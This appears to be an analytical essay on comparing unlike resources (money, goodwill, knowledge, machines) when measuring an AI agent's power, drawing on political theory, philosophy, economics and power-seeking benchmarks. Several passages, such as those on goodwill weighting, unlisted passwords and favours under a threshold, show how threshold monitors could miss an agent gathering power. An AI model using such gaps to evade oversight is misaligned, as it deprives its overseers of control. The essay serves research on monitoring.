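# Comparing unlike resources when measuring an agent's power or option value

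## Resources, abilities and power: the terms and the problem

Many political theorists and AI researchers understand power as the ability to bring about a range of outcomes or attain a range of goals. People, states and machines gain it in very different ways, such as acquiring money, making friends, learning things or taking physical control of equipment. AI safety researchers want to measure power because many of them expect capable AI systems to pursue it as a means to almost any end. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this expectation into a mathematical theory. But anyone who measures power with a single number has to decide, at least implicitly, how much money is worth how many friends, and it is not obvious that this question has an answer.

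Suppose an AI agent books travel, answers suppliers and files reports for a company. While doing this work, it could gain control of a departmental budget, win the goodwill of a systems administrator who would then do it favours, learn how the company's internal systems fit together, or take control of a machine and run its own programs there. Which of these actions would be the most power-seeking?

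Resources are things an agent holds or controls that help it bring about outcomes, such as money, contacts, knowledge and machines. Accountants measure budgets in dollars and engineers measure machines in processor hours, but nobody has a standard unit for an administrator's goodwill. The relative value of these resources also depends on what else the agent has or can do. Knowledge of the internal systems may be useless to an agent that cannot log in, but worth more than the whole budget to one that can.

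### What a measure can count

The simplest measure of an agent's power adds up its resources. Scholars of international relations long measured the power of states this way, but many theorists gave it up because predictions based on resources often failed. Baldwin (1979), in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, called this the "paradox of unrealized power", and the American defeat in Vietnam is a clear example. Some explain such defeats by saying that the stronger side used its resources badly, but Baldwin preferred to say that the loser "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker", meaning that its resources didn't suit the contest. How much power a resource gives depends on who is trying to get whom to do what. Baldwin pointed out that oil and uranium were not power resources before the nineteenth century because no one had any use for them. A resource can also become a liability,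 since a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would lose.

That suggests counting outcomes instead. The political theorist Keith Dowding, whom *power and luck* (2012) quotes, uses the term "outcome power" for an actor's ability to bring outcomes about or help to do so. Peter Morriss similarly treats power as a capacity to bring something about, distinct from both the resource behind it and the occasion of its use, according to the summary in *Power analysis* (Guzzini, 2010). Morriss accuses people who reduce power to resources of a "vehicle fallacy". Dowding replies in *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008) that there is no fallacy if one measures resources relationally, so that the power of money, for example, depends on how much of it everyone else has. The reply seems right, but measuring a budget by what it can do against other people's budgets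 is already close to counting outcomes.

For the office agent, an outcome measure starts from what the agent could make happen, such as paying a supplier, deleting an account or running a program overnight. The budget and the administrator's goodwill can then be compared by the outcomes they make possible, because either might get the program running. If they make exactly the same outcomes possible with the same reliability, they give the agent the same power, so the comparison doesn't require a dollar value for goodwill.

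A goal sorts outcomes, the things that can happen, into better and worse, or into success and failure. Some recent work on AI systems meant to protect human power measures that power by counting goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures, roughly, the effective number of goals a person can achieve, given what the person knows and how others behave. In the version in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), someone who can choose any of $k$ goals and be certain of attaining it has power $\log_2 k$. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise sums over candidate goals, regardless of which ones the person holds.

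These approaches still depend on weights, which now enter through the list of goals or outcomes. *A Fair Objective* includes an axiom of neutrality, under which power depends only on how attainable the various goals are, not on which goals they are. This gives every goal on the list equal weight, so the result depends heavily on how the list is drawn up. Suppose the budget would let the office agent attain any one of eight goals for sure, and the machine any one of four. The formula gives the budget $\log_2 8 = 3$ and the machine $\log_2 4 = 2$. If the person who drew up the list then splits each of the machine's goals into four, so that "run the sales forecast" becomes a separate goal for each of four regions, the machine's score rises to $\log_2 16 = 4$ and exceeds the budget's, though nothing in the office has changed. Outcome measures have the same problem, because someone has to decide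 which differences are large enough for two outcomes to count as distinct.

It is still useful to describe resources in terms of the abilities they give an agent. A company or regulator can sensibly argue about how much it matters whether an agent can delete accounts, but mostly can't argue sensibly about how many dollars a friendly administrator is worth, at least until someone says what the friendliness is for.

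### Incommensurable and incomparable

Comparing a budget with a friendship might raise two problems, incommensurability and incomparability, which writers often conflate. Two things are incommensurable when they have no common unit for measuring both and trading them off. They are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, insists on the distinction because the lack of a common unit does not by itself prevent a ranking.

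Some resources in the office example are plausibly incommensurable but still easy to rank. Control of every machine in the company clearly gives an agent more power than a nod from the receptionist, though hardly anyone could say how many nods a machine is worth. In Chang's terms, this comparison is ordinal (first, second, third). A cardinal scale, such as a yardstick, would also give the size of the gap.

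The standard example of incomparability comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells it. A person must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. The argument concludes that neither career is better than the other and that they are not equally good. Philosophers dispute this argument, and some think that vagueness or ignorance explains the case.

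The vocabulary in the literature is unsettled. The Stanford entry uses "incommensurable" for Raz's careers. Chang calls two things "incomparable" only when no positive relation holds between them. She thinks there are four such relations: better, worse, equal and "on a par".

Chang also points out that every comparison is made in some respect. One stick can be greater than another in length or in mass, but not simply greater. Two careers may be incomparable in well-being but comparable in economic security. Likewise, the budget and the administrator's goodwill may be easy to rank as means of getting a server by Friday but hard to rank as sources of power in general. Some resources will therefore seem incomparable only because no one has specified the respect in which to compare them.

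### Option value

Option value, an idea from economics, is the value of keeping choices open before one knows which of them one will want. It can make a resource worth having even if its owner never uses it. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, trace the idea to a 1964 article by the economist Burton Weisbrod, who imagined a privately owned park containing something unique, such as giant sequoias. The owner charges every visitor the most that visitor would pay and still loses money, so ordinary reasoning about efficiency favours closing the park. But other people, including some who will never visit, would pay something to keep the option of visiting, and the owner has no way to charge them. Closing the park could therefore be a mistake. According to Reiling and Anderson, option value matters when people are unsure whether they will want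 the good, cannot store it, have no good substitute, and would find it extremely expensive to restore.

Ten years after Weisbrod, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out a related quantity that depends on learning. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains it with a tract of land that an owner can develop now, develop later or preserve. Development is irreversible, and the owner will learn next period how much each use is worth. Write $B_0$ for next period's benefit from preserved land and $B_1$ for the benefit from developed land. The value of waiting to decide is then

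$$\mathbb{E}[\max(B_0, B_1)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[B_0], \mathbb{E}[B_1]).$$

Say that preserved land will yield 6 for certain, while developed land will yield 10 or 0 with equal chances. An owner who must commit today compares 6 with an average of 5, preserves the land and gets 6. An owner who can wait gets 10 half of the time and 6 the other half, which averages 8. The open option is worth 2. The difference can never be negative, because the average of the best choices is at least as large as the best of the averages. (Fisher also argued that this quantity is the same as the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had defined for business investment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, later showed that the two differ: the environmental version captures the value of learning given that one preserves, the investment version the net value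 of preserving when one will learn.)

Uncertainty about one's own future tastes can also make options valuable. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied people who choose among sets of options, knowing that they will later pick a single item, and who never rank a set below any of its subsets. He showed that their choices can be represented as those of a person uncertain about future tastes. With "possible goals" in place of "future tastes", this is very nearly a theory of power. However, Weisbrod's park-goers state their option value in money, and Fisher's landowner can do the same, while an agent with many possible goals has no such common measure, so somebody has to supply the weights.

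### States, actions and rewards

Several measures of power use a standard model of step-by-step choice, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal. A discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. Turner and colleagues define the states, actions and transitions separately, as a "rewardless" process, which makes it convenient to hold the world fixed and vary the goal when measuring power.

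A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The optimal value of a state $s$ is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can collect from there:

$$V^*_R(s,\gamma) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

Another name for the same quantity is attainable utility.

For example, suppose a robot is in a hall with two doors, one to an archive and one to a workshop. It can stay in the hall or go through either door, but both doors lock permanently behind it. There are three possible goals, one for each room, and each gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends in that room and 0 for every step elsewhere. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot already in the right room receives a total of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. If the goal is the archive, a robot starting in the hall misses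 the first step's reward and receives 9, while a robot starting in the workshop can never reach the archive and receives 0.

| Robot is in | Goal: archive | Goal: workshop | Goal: hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Archive | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Workshop | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With equal weight on the three goals, the robot has the most power in the hall, which averages 9.33 against 3.33 for each of the other rooms. The hall keeps its lead under most other weightings. Even if the hall goal gets no weight, the archive overtakes the hall only when the archive goal has more than nine tenths of the weight. The ranking of the archive and the workshop, however, depends entirely on the weights, and no fact about doors or locks can settle it. If the archive goal gets 60 percent of the weight and the workshop goal gets 40, the archive scores 6 and the workshop 4, and if those weights are swapped,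 the workshop leads by the same margin.

Building the model also means choosing what its states record, and goodwill and knowledge count only if they are included. The optimal value assumes the best possible policy, as though the agent already knew how its world works. If the states list only bank balances and machines, the office agent that studies the internal systems gains nothing in the model, because the optimal value already assumes it knows everything it could learn.

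### Why the scale decides the verdict

Researchers measure power largely to judge behaviour. A monitor flags an action as power-seeking when the action raises or changes some measure by more than a set amount. Turner and colleagues instead compare actions, and say that one seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states where the agent has at least as much power. Both methods depend on differences in measured power, which in turn depend on the scale chosen. If goodwill has a small weight, an agent can win over the entire IT department without being flagged.

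Practical tests of AI systems often avoid putting different resources on a single scale, which limits the comparisons they can make. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking in leading AI models, uses five automated judges to look for actions that the task did not strictly require, one each for self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, environment modification and strategic concealment. This yes-or-no rule avoids having to compare the value of money and machines, but it also provides no way to rank taking an unneeded password below seizing a budget. The researchers also noticed that their judges tended to be too strict. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of AI agents, similarly defines power-seeking as action aimed mainly at more "control, influence, or surplus resources" than short-term survival requires. Joining the three with "or" avoids having to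 weight them, but an agent that trades some influence for a larger surplus counts as power-seeking regardless of how much of one it trades for the other.

Percentages can make unlike things look as if they shared a unit. *PropensityBench* (2025) puts language models under graded pressure to misbehave, and one kind of pressure is the prospect of more power. Its scales for influence and formal authority both run from under 5% of the organisation to 99.9%, and its scale for restricted information runs from under 5% of the organisation's data to between 95% and 99%. The benchmark uses these percentages to vary the temptation, not to measure how much power a model has. Using them to measure power would require deciding whether 5% of a company's data is equivalent to 5% of its chain of command. The answer would depend on what the data contained, since payroll records would probably give a model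 more power than canteen menus.

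## Whether unlike resources have a common measure

A company's data and its chain of command have no obvious common unit, but people often compare things this different. They trade favours for money, work out what they would give up to run an errand and choose one offer over another. Each suggests a way to put unlike resources on one scale, but several political scientists and philosophers doubt that any such scale works in general.

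Two hard cases are useful for testing the arguments on both sides. The first is a friendship that would end if it were sold. For example, the office agent's administrator helps the agent out of goodwill, and would stop if they learned that the agent had sold that help to another department. The second is knowledge, such as a map of the company's internal systems, which the agent can give away and still keep.

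### What things trade for

If people trade two resources, the exchange rate measures how much one is worth in terms of the other. If the office agent can buy machine time at \$100 an hour, then \$1,000 and ten hours of machine time seem to give it the same power.

James Coleman's *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) turns this idea into a mathematical model of power. *Punctuated equilibrium in a non-linear system of action* (Timmermans, 2008) sets out the model, in which each actor controls some share of each resource and has some interest in each. The resources can include more than consumer goods. In Timmermans's example, a company planning a power station needs finance from the banks, a cooling-water licence from the water authority and land from farmers, who might sell if they get permission to build wind turbines.

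Write $c_{ij}$ for the share of resource $j$ that actor $i$ controls, and $x_{ji}$ for the actor's interest in it. Each actor's interests add up to 1, and so do the shares of each resource. The actor's utility is the product of its shares, each raised to the power of its interest: $U_i = \prod_j c_{ij}^{x_{ji}}$. When trading settles down, the value $v_j$ of each resource and the power $r_i$ of each actor satisfy

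$$v_j = \sum_i x_{ji}\, r_i, \qquad r_i = \sum_j c_{ij}\, v_j.$$

A resource is valuable if powerful actors are interested in it, and an actor is powerful if it controls valuable resources. Because each definition depends on the other, one has to solve the equations for value and power together, with total power set at 1.

Suppose the office agent and the administrator start out like this:

| | Agent | Administrator |
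|---|---|---|
| Controls | \$30,000 budget | 900 machine hours |
| Interest in budget | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Interest in machine time | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Each controls all of one resource, so the agent's power equals the value of the budget, $v$, and the administrator's equals the value of the machine time, $1 - v$. The first equation becomes $v = 0.4v + 0.2(1 - v)$, so $v = 0.25$. The machine time is therefore worth three times as much as the budget, or \$90,000, which is \$100 an hour. At that price the agent spends \$18,000 on 180 hours. If the administrator's interest in the budget rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the price of an hour falls to \$50 and the agent's power rises from 0.25 to 0.4, even though the agent has done nothing and acquired nothing.

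However, Whitmeyer (1997), in *Applying General Equilibrium Analysis & Game Theory to Exchange Networks*, points out that the calculation of this single price assumes so many actors of each type that none of them can affect it. In his example of a widget seller and a buyer alone on a desert island, any price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum is possible, and the outcome depends on how they bargain. In game theory, the "core" is the set of deals that no group of actors could improve on for itself. The core shrinks to a single price only as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, and Whitmeyer sees no reason to expect that price to be the most likely one when there are few of them.

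In the office, the core is very large. Each side starts with none of the other's resource, which gives it zero utility under the formula, so both sides prefer any deal that leaves each with some of both resources to no deal. The agent might get 540 hours for \$6,000 (about \$11 an hour) if it bargains hard, or about 77 hours for \$24,000 (roughly \$311 an hour) if the administrator does. After either deal, no further trade would benefit both sides.

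A person's position in a network of traders doesn't settle the matter either. In one standard experiment, three people stand in a line, and in each round the middle one can split 24 points with one neighbour. Bienenstock and Bonacich concluded that the middle person takes all 24. Whitmeyer replied that over repeated rounds the two end people can take turns sitting out, and the middle person's average could then be anything from 0 to 24.

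Some power is exercised without a trade, so nobody quotes a price for it. Baldwin's *Power and Social Exchange* (1978) gives the example of someone who gets another person to take off a sweater by secretly controlling the temperature of the room. An office agent that quietly changes a default setting gains influence in the same way.

Friendship fits the exchange model badly. Coleman noticed a similar difficulty in the "marriage market", where each person has only one thing to barter and monogamy stops the parties from adjusting quantities until the two sides are equal in value. Raz saw a deeper difficulty in the case, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of someone who is indignant at being offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month. He held that believing companionship and money are incommensurable is part of what qualifies a person for companionship. He did not think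 companionship was worth more than money. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

But Raz's argument is about what a friend must believe, and someone measuring power need not be one of the friends. An observer can still ask how large a budget would have achieved the same result as the administrator's goodwill.

The model doesn't account correctly for knowledge, because an agent can sell knowledge and still have it. If the agent sells its map of the systems to the administrator, both have the whole map, and their shares add up to 200%. Scaling the shares back to 100% would record the agent as having lost half of what it knows. A secret causes less trouble, because an agent that sells one does give up being the only one who knows it.

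### What power costs

Another proposal compares resources by what it costs to get a given result with each of them. Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games*, argued that a measure of power should include the changes that one party, A, can cause in the behaviour of another, B, as well as what it costs A to acquire or use the power and what it would cost B to refuse. Harsanyi calls this last cost the strength of A's power. The philosopher Alvin Goldman similarly argued in the 1970s that, other things equal, someone who can get an outcome only at great cost has less power over it than someone who can get it at little cost.

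This proposal needs two premises. One, which is plausible, is that costs let us compare very different means to the same end. In *Power and Social Exchange*, Baldwin imagines a customer who wants a shopkeeper to sell a loaf of bread. The customer could pull out a gun, beg, offer a million dollars or pay the price on the tag. These methods have almost nothing in common, but it's easy to see that paying that price probably balances cost and benefit best.

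The other premise, that all the costs can be expressed in one unit, is much harder to defend. Using the gun to get a loaf risks prison, and begging for one means losing some dignity. Adding either to the price of a loaf requires a rate for converting it into dollars, which is the kind of rate the cost measure was supposed to supply. We can rank using the gun below paying without such a rate, but only because prison is so obviously worse than paying for bread.

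Harsanyi's two kinds of cost can also rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose one agent can make a threat that takes a day to prepare, and the administrator would lose a month's work by defying it. Another agent can make a request that takes a minute, and the administrator would suffer only slight embarrassment by refusing. The threat has more strength, but the request takes less effort to make. To say which agent has more power, one needs a formula that combines the two costs.

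It's not clear what an agent gives up by using a friendship. Asking for a favour may strain it or, if the friend likes to be asked, strengthen it. Replacing a lost friendship may take years, and money does little to speed this up. Knowledge usually takes a lot of resources to acquire and almost none to reuse. If the agent spends 50 hours mapping the systems, that comes to 50 hours per use if it uses the map once and half an hour per use if it uses it a hundred times. So estimating the resources spent per use requires guessing how often the agent will use the knowledge.

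### What an agent chooses

An agent's own choices might reveal an exchange rate between unlike resources. A researcher could offer the office agent either the administrator's goodwill or a sum of money, and raise the sum until the agent switched to the money. If it turned down \$3,000 and took \$3,100, the goodwill would seem to be worth between those amounts to the agent. This inference assumes that the agent picks whichever option it ranks higher, that its picks are consistent, and that it ranks the options by how much power they give.

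All three assumptions can fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguishes optimising, which means choosing an option at least as good as every alternative, from maximising, which requires only that no alternative is better. A maximiser may choose either of two incomparable options, so its choice doesn't show which is worth more.

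The choices may also be inconsistent with each other. The person who chose music over law may reasonably switch to a slightly worse legal career if offered one, since neither career seems better. For the same reason, they may then switch to a musical career slightly worse than their original one. Since the original is clearly better, they may then pay a small fee to return to it. Each step seems permissible, but the person ends up where they started with less money. Someone inferring exchange rates from these swaps would conclude first that the worse musical career was at least as good as the original, and then that it was not.

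Philosophers have proposed ways to stop the cycle. John Broome thinks a person should stick to the first decision unless prepared to disown it. Chang thinks that when the reasons we are given run out, we can create new ones by committing to an option. If she is right, a long run of consistent choices may reflect a commitment rather than a comparison that existed beforehand.

The more serious problem for measuring power is that even a perfectly consistent agent's choices reveal only what it wants for its own goal. An agent whose only job is paying suppliers might prefer a modest budget to every machine in the building. That preference reflects its job, and we can infer very little from it about which resource would let the agent do more.

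Offering to trade a friendship can change the friendship. If an agent accepts \$3,100 for the administrator's goodwill, that goodwill will probably disappear. When an agent trades knowledge, there is often no sacrifice to observe, because the agent can teach what it knows and still know it. A researcher could still observe how many hours of other work the agent gives up to learn something, but this shows the value of learning it, not the price of parting with it.

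### Power over different people and matters

In an influential 1957 paper, the political scientist Robert Dahl described power as one party getting another to do something the other would not otherwise do. Power in this sense always has a domain (the people it affects) and a scope (the matters in which it affects them). The administrator's goodwill gives the office agent power over one person in many matters. The map of the systems may give it power over hundreds of people in one matter, such as whether their files open. The map therefore gives more power than the goodwill by a count of people but less by a count of matters, and we can't determine which count to use by observing who does what.

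*Measuring Organizational Power* (Meier, 1980) reports Dahl's conclusion that one can rank actors by power only if they deal with the same people in fairly similar activities. Any broader comparison requires a judgement about which differences matter. In a passage that Baldwin quotes, Dahl said that whether power is comparable depends on the needs of research and theory, and that the same is true of animals, plants and atoms. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the judgement arbitrary, but it also means that two researchers with different purposes can use different scales, and neither need be wrong.

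Meier tried to satisfy Dahl's condition by studying 127 American federal agencies, all of which depend on Congress and the President for their resources. Even among these agencies, resources alone were a poor guide to power. The Social Security Administration and the National Institutes of Health were both well funded, but Meier judged the NIH far more powerful because it largely set its own priorities, while detailed legislation constrained the Social Security Administration. He also compared his scores for 20 agricultural bureaus with ratings from 22 outside experts. The ratings correlated at 0.53 with his scores for resources, but at only 0.17 with his scores for autonomy. Meier suspected that the experts might be at fault, since many were reluctant to rank bureaus they knew little about. Either way, autonomy seems harder to agree on than money, even among agencies that answer to the same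 people.

Theorists still rely on such judgements. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) discusses a formal model by Görlach and Motz in which the researcher decides, case by case, which utilities are relevant to power. Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund go further in *power and luck*, arguing that every conception of power depends on a moral and political viewpoint. Dahl's argument requires only that researchers choose which people and matters are relevant, and they might do so for purely practical reasons.

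### Nothing that works like money

In 1927 the political theorist G. E. G. Catlin wrote that economics could not have become a science without money, and that politics needed its own unit. Talcott Parsons and Karl Deutsch later suggested that power was the currency of politics. Baldwin replied in *Money and Power* (1971) that they had confused a resource with a relation. Money is a resource that a person holds, whereas purchasing power is a relation, the ability to get someone to sell. A political counterpart to money would have to be a resource that works on almost anyone for almost any purpose.

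Baldwin thinks that no political resource comes close to money in fungibility, which is how readily a resource serves different purposes. The owner of an oil field can easily sell it and buy a factory, but a state that can deter an atomic attack, he writes, will find it hard to turn that ability into leadership of the Third World. He expects money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats to rank high in fungibility, and hula hoops and two-headed goats to rank low.

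A defender of common measures can point out that barter has rates too, since someone who swaps one cow for two pigs has a rate without any money. But money also keeps rates consistent with each other. Four resources that people barter directly have six rates, and those rates need not be consistent. Suppose a favour from the administrator gets the agent ten machine hours, and an hour sells for \$100. The favour should then be worth \$1,000, but an administrator who is offered \$1,000 for one may well report the agent. In an ordinary market, traders would profit from a gap like this until it closed. Nobody can do that here, because the agent can't resell the administrator's favours.

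Baldwin's contrast is one of degree, since money has limits too. An American quarter won't work in a French vending machine, and Baldwin lists atomic bombs, nerve gas and certain kinds of friendship among the things that money ordinarily can't buy. Knowledge is more fungible than friendship but would make a terrible currency, because a buyer would keep the knowledge after paying with it and could spend it again.

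### The same resource in different hands

Sen argues that the same resource gives different people different abilities. A bicycle, for example, gives more mobility to someone who can ride it than to someone who can't. Writers who follow Sen use the term "conversion factors" for the personal and social circumstances that determine how much a person can do with a resource. If power is the ability to bring about outcomes, these differences between people mean that no amount of a resource corresponds to a fixed amount of power. This applies even to money. Baldwin notes that severe disabilities can make it hard for a person to buy things, however much money they have.

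Suppose an agent with a login could do twelve more tasks if it had the map of the systems, and three more if it had \$1,000. If all tasks count equally and each further \$1,000 also adds three tasks, the map is worth \$4,000 to that agent. The map is worth nothing to an agent without a login, because it makes no more tasks possible.

If the login is also listed as a resource, the map and login together are worth twelve tasks to either agent, but this doesn't give a value for the map alone. Each is useless without the other, so all twelve tasks could be credited to either one, and splitting the credit evenly would be another choice of rule. Sen's own answer was to compare what people are able to do rather than what they have. This avoids the problem of conversion but still requires deciding how much each ability counts.

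Friendship is an extreme case, since the administrator's goodwill towards this agent is useless to anyone else. Agents can pass knowledge to each other, but identical copies of the map may be worth \$4,000 to one agent and nothing to another.

### Small improvements

None of the objections so far rules out a hidden scale that a sufficiently careful observer could find. The small-improvement argument, which underlies Raz's example of the two careers, tries to do so. Applied to power in general, it runs:

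1. The administrator's goodwill gives the agent neither more nor less power than a \$20,000 budget.
2. A \$20,100 budget gives it more power than a \$20,000 budget.
3. A \$20,100 budget does not give it more power than the goodwill.
4. Therefore the goodwill and the \$20,000 budget do not give it equal power either.

The conclusion follows because, if the two resources were equal, anything better than one would also be better than the other. That conclusion would rule out any measure that gives each resource a single number, since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

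The easiest reply is that we don't know what the goodwill is worth. Perhaps it is really worth \$23,700, so the first premise is false. This reply preserves the common scale, but only by assuming an exact figure that nobody knows how to find.

A more popular reply appeals to vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even once we count their hairs. "Gives more power than" may have borderline cases too. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Broome argues that vagueness even rules out incommensurability, but his argument rests on a disputed principle about comparisons. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* casts doubt on that principle and sets out a formal model that allows both vagueness and incommensurability.

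If the vagueness view is right, many scales are acceptable. The goodwill might be worth \$15,000 on one and \$30,000 on another, with neither scale better than the other. A \$40,000 budget clearly gives more power than the goodwill, a \$5,000 budget clearly gives less, and there is no definite answer about whether a \$20,000 budget gives more or less.

Chang replies that the two resources are comparable but "on a par". In her main example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that one small difference of a single kind can't make comparable things incomparable, so every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo,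 is comparable with Mozart.

The same reasoning would apply to budgets. A \$1 budget clearly gives less power than the administrator's goodwill, and adding one dollar at a time never seems to make the two incomparable. But this closely resembles the paradox of the heap, in which adding one grain of sand at a time never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, which is some reason to prefer the vagueness view.

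Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity is easier to apply to measurement. In it, one thing is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and two things are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either. If we apply it to power, two monitors could use different exchange rates between goodwill and money without either making a mistake.

These puzzles don't arise for a narrower comparison, such as how likely each resource is to get the agent a server by Friday, because probabilities are always comparable. If both chances are 90%, the resources are equal in this respect. If the extra \$100 raises the budget's chance, the larger budget beats the goodwill; otherwise, it is no better than the smaller budget.

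Comparing knowledge with other resources is often unnecessary, because an agent can share knowledge without losing it. An agent that tells the administrator about a fault it has found may gain goodwill and still know everything it knew before. Having both knowledge and goodwill is better than having only one, whatever the exchange rate between them.

### Rates that hold locally

Within a fixed setting, then, rates between unlike resources do exist. Let $p(b, g)$ be the chance that a particular agent attains a particular goal with a budget of $b$ dollars and $g$ favours from the administrator. The value of one favour is the extra budget $d$ that would make up for losing it:

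$$p(b + d,\ g - 1) = p(b,\ g).$$

This requires no sale of the friendship, and it applies equally well to knowledge if one replaces the favour with the map. It does require someone to specify the agent, the goal and the circumstances, and the answer can change completely with any of them. Suppose the office agent has one favour to call on and enough money for everything except machine time, which it could rent from an outside supplier at \$100 an hour:

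| Setting | Budget that replaces one favour |
|---|---|
| Ten-hour job | \$1,000 |
| Two-hour job | \$200 |
| Ten-hour job, administrator on leave | \$0 |
| Ten-hour job on data that must stay in the building | No sum is enough |

Setting a single rate for all four settings requires deciding how much each one matters, and the last has no figure to average. Composite indices of power avoid this difficulty by fixing the rates in advance. If a monitor took its rate from the ordinary ten-hour job and flagged gains above \$5,000, an agent could collect four favours unflagged, even if they gave it access to data that it could not buy at any price.

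## Adding up resources in an index

A composite index turns several scores into one number. Its designer usually scores each resource, converts the scores to a common range, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. These steps fix the exchange rates between the resources, even if the designer never calculates them.

Suppose a company builds an index for the office agent from two resources, the budget it controls and the number of staff who would do it a favour. The designer sets a range of \$0 to \$100,000 for the budget and 0 to 20 for the contacts, and gives each half of the weight. An agent with \$20,000 and eight contacts then scores 0.2 for budget, 0.4 for contacts and 0.3 overall. In general, for amounts $x_1$ and $x_2$, maximums $M_1$ and $M_2$, and weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the index is

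$$I = w_1\frac{x_1}{M_1} + w_2\frac{x_2}{M_2}.$$

One unit of the second resource is therefore worth $(w_2/w_1)(M_1/M_2)$ units of the first, which makes a contact worth \$5,000. If the designer decides that 40 is a more realistic maximum for contacts, the value of a contact drops to \$2,500, even though the weights are still equal.

The choice of what to score matters just as much. A simple count of contacts gives the receptionist the same weight as the finance director. Passwords aren't on the list, so the agent could collect every password in the company without raising its score. Index designers also tend to score whatever has good statistics. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, points out that military spending, a common stand-in for military strength, also rises with cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corruption. Nigeria's GDP grew by 89% overnight in 2014 when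 statisticians updated their method, but no serious scholar would say the country's power had almost doubled.

### An index of national power

The most widely used index of this kind is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* gives scores for every state from 1816 to 2022, using six components: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. The project converts each state's amount of each component into a share of the total for all states, then averages the six shares with equal weights, so 1% of the world's soldiers counts as much as 1% of its iron and steel production.

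Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) gives the example of a state with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076, which average 0.031. If a figure is missing, the project averages the others, which in effect changes the weights. Without its last share, the same state would score 0.022. About a sixth of the yearly scores lack at least one component. A single wrong figure can also change a score substantially. A typing error put Russia's armed forces in 2000 at 15.2 million instead of about one million, and correcting it lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

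Shares also depend on who else is in the comparison. Kadera and Sorokin (2004), in *Measuring national power*, showed that when states enter or leave the group, CINC can show one state overtaking another when nothing of the kind has happened, and can hide cases where it has. The same thing can happen in the office. Suppose agents A and B are the only two at first, and C joins later:

| Agent | Budget | Machine hours | Score before C joins | Score after C joins |
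|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | \$60,000 | 100 | 0.425 | 0.325 |
| B | \$40,000 | 300 | 0.575 | 0.275 |
| C | \$0 | 1,600 | | 0.400 |

C's arrival raises the total number of machine hours from 400 to 2,000, so each hour counts for a fifth of what it did before. A overtakes B, although neither has gained or lost anything. The index lowers the value of an hour even if C's hours are on a system that A and B can't use, so the change can't always be defended on the grounds that machine time is worth less when there is plenty of it.

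The CINC codebook distinguishes material capabilities from power, and states that it does not try to find the best predictor of success in diplomacy, crisis or war. Kitchen thinks that foreign policy analysts make a category mistake when they read the scores as a state's general ability to impose its will.

### Adding or multiplying

To address this problem, Kadera and Sorokin proposed a version of the index that uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. For two scores, it is the square root of their product. Applied to the shares of A and B, it puts B ahead by a factor of about 1.41 both before and after C joins, because the totals cancel out. For the same reason, changing the maximum number of contacts from 20 to 40 would rescale every agent's score equally and would not change the ranking.

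However, multiplying brings in an exchange rate of its own, which depends on what the agent already has. Take an office agent with \$90,000 and two contacts, and return to the original ranges. It can gain either another \$10,000 or one more contact:

| | Budget score | Contact score | Adding (equal weights) | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| \$10,000 more | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.550 | 0.316 |
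| One more contact | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.525 | 0.367 |

If the index adds the resources, the money increases the agent's power twice as much as the contact does. If the index multiplies them, the contact increases the agent's power about four times as much as the money does. A monitor that flagged any rise above 0.03 would flag only the money under addition and only the contact under multiplication.

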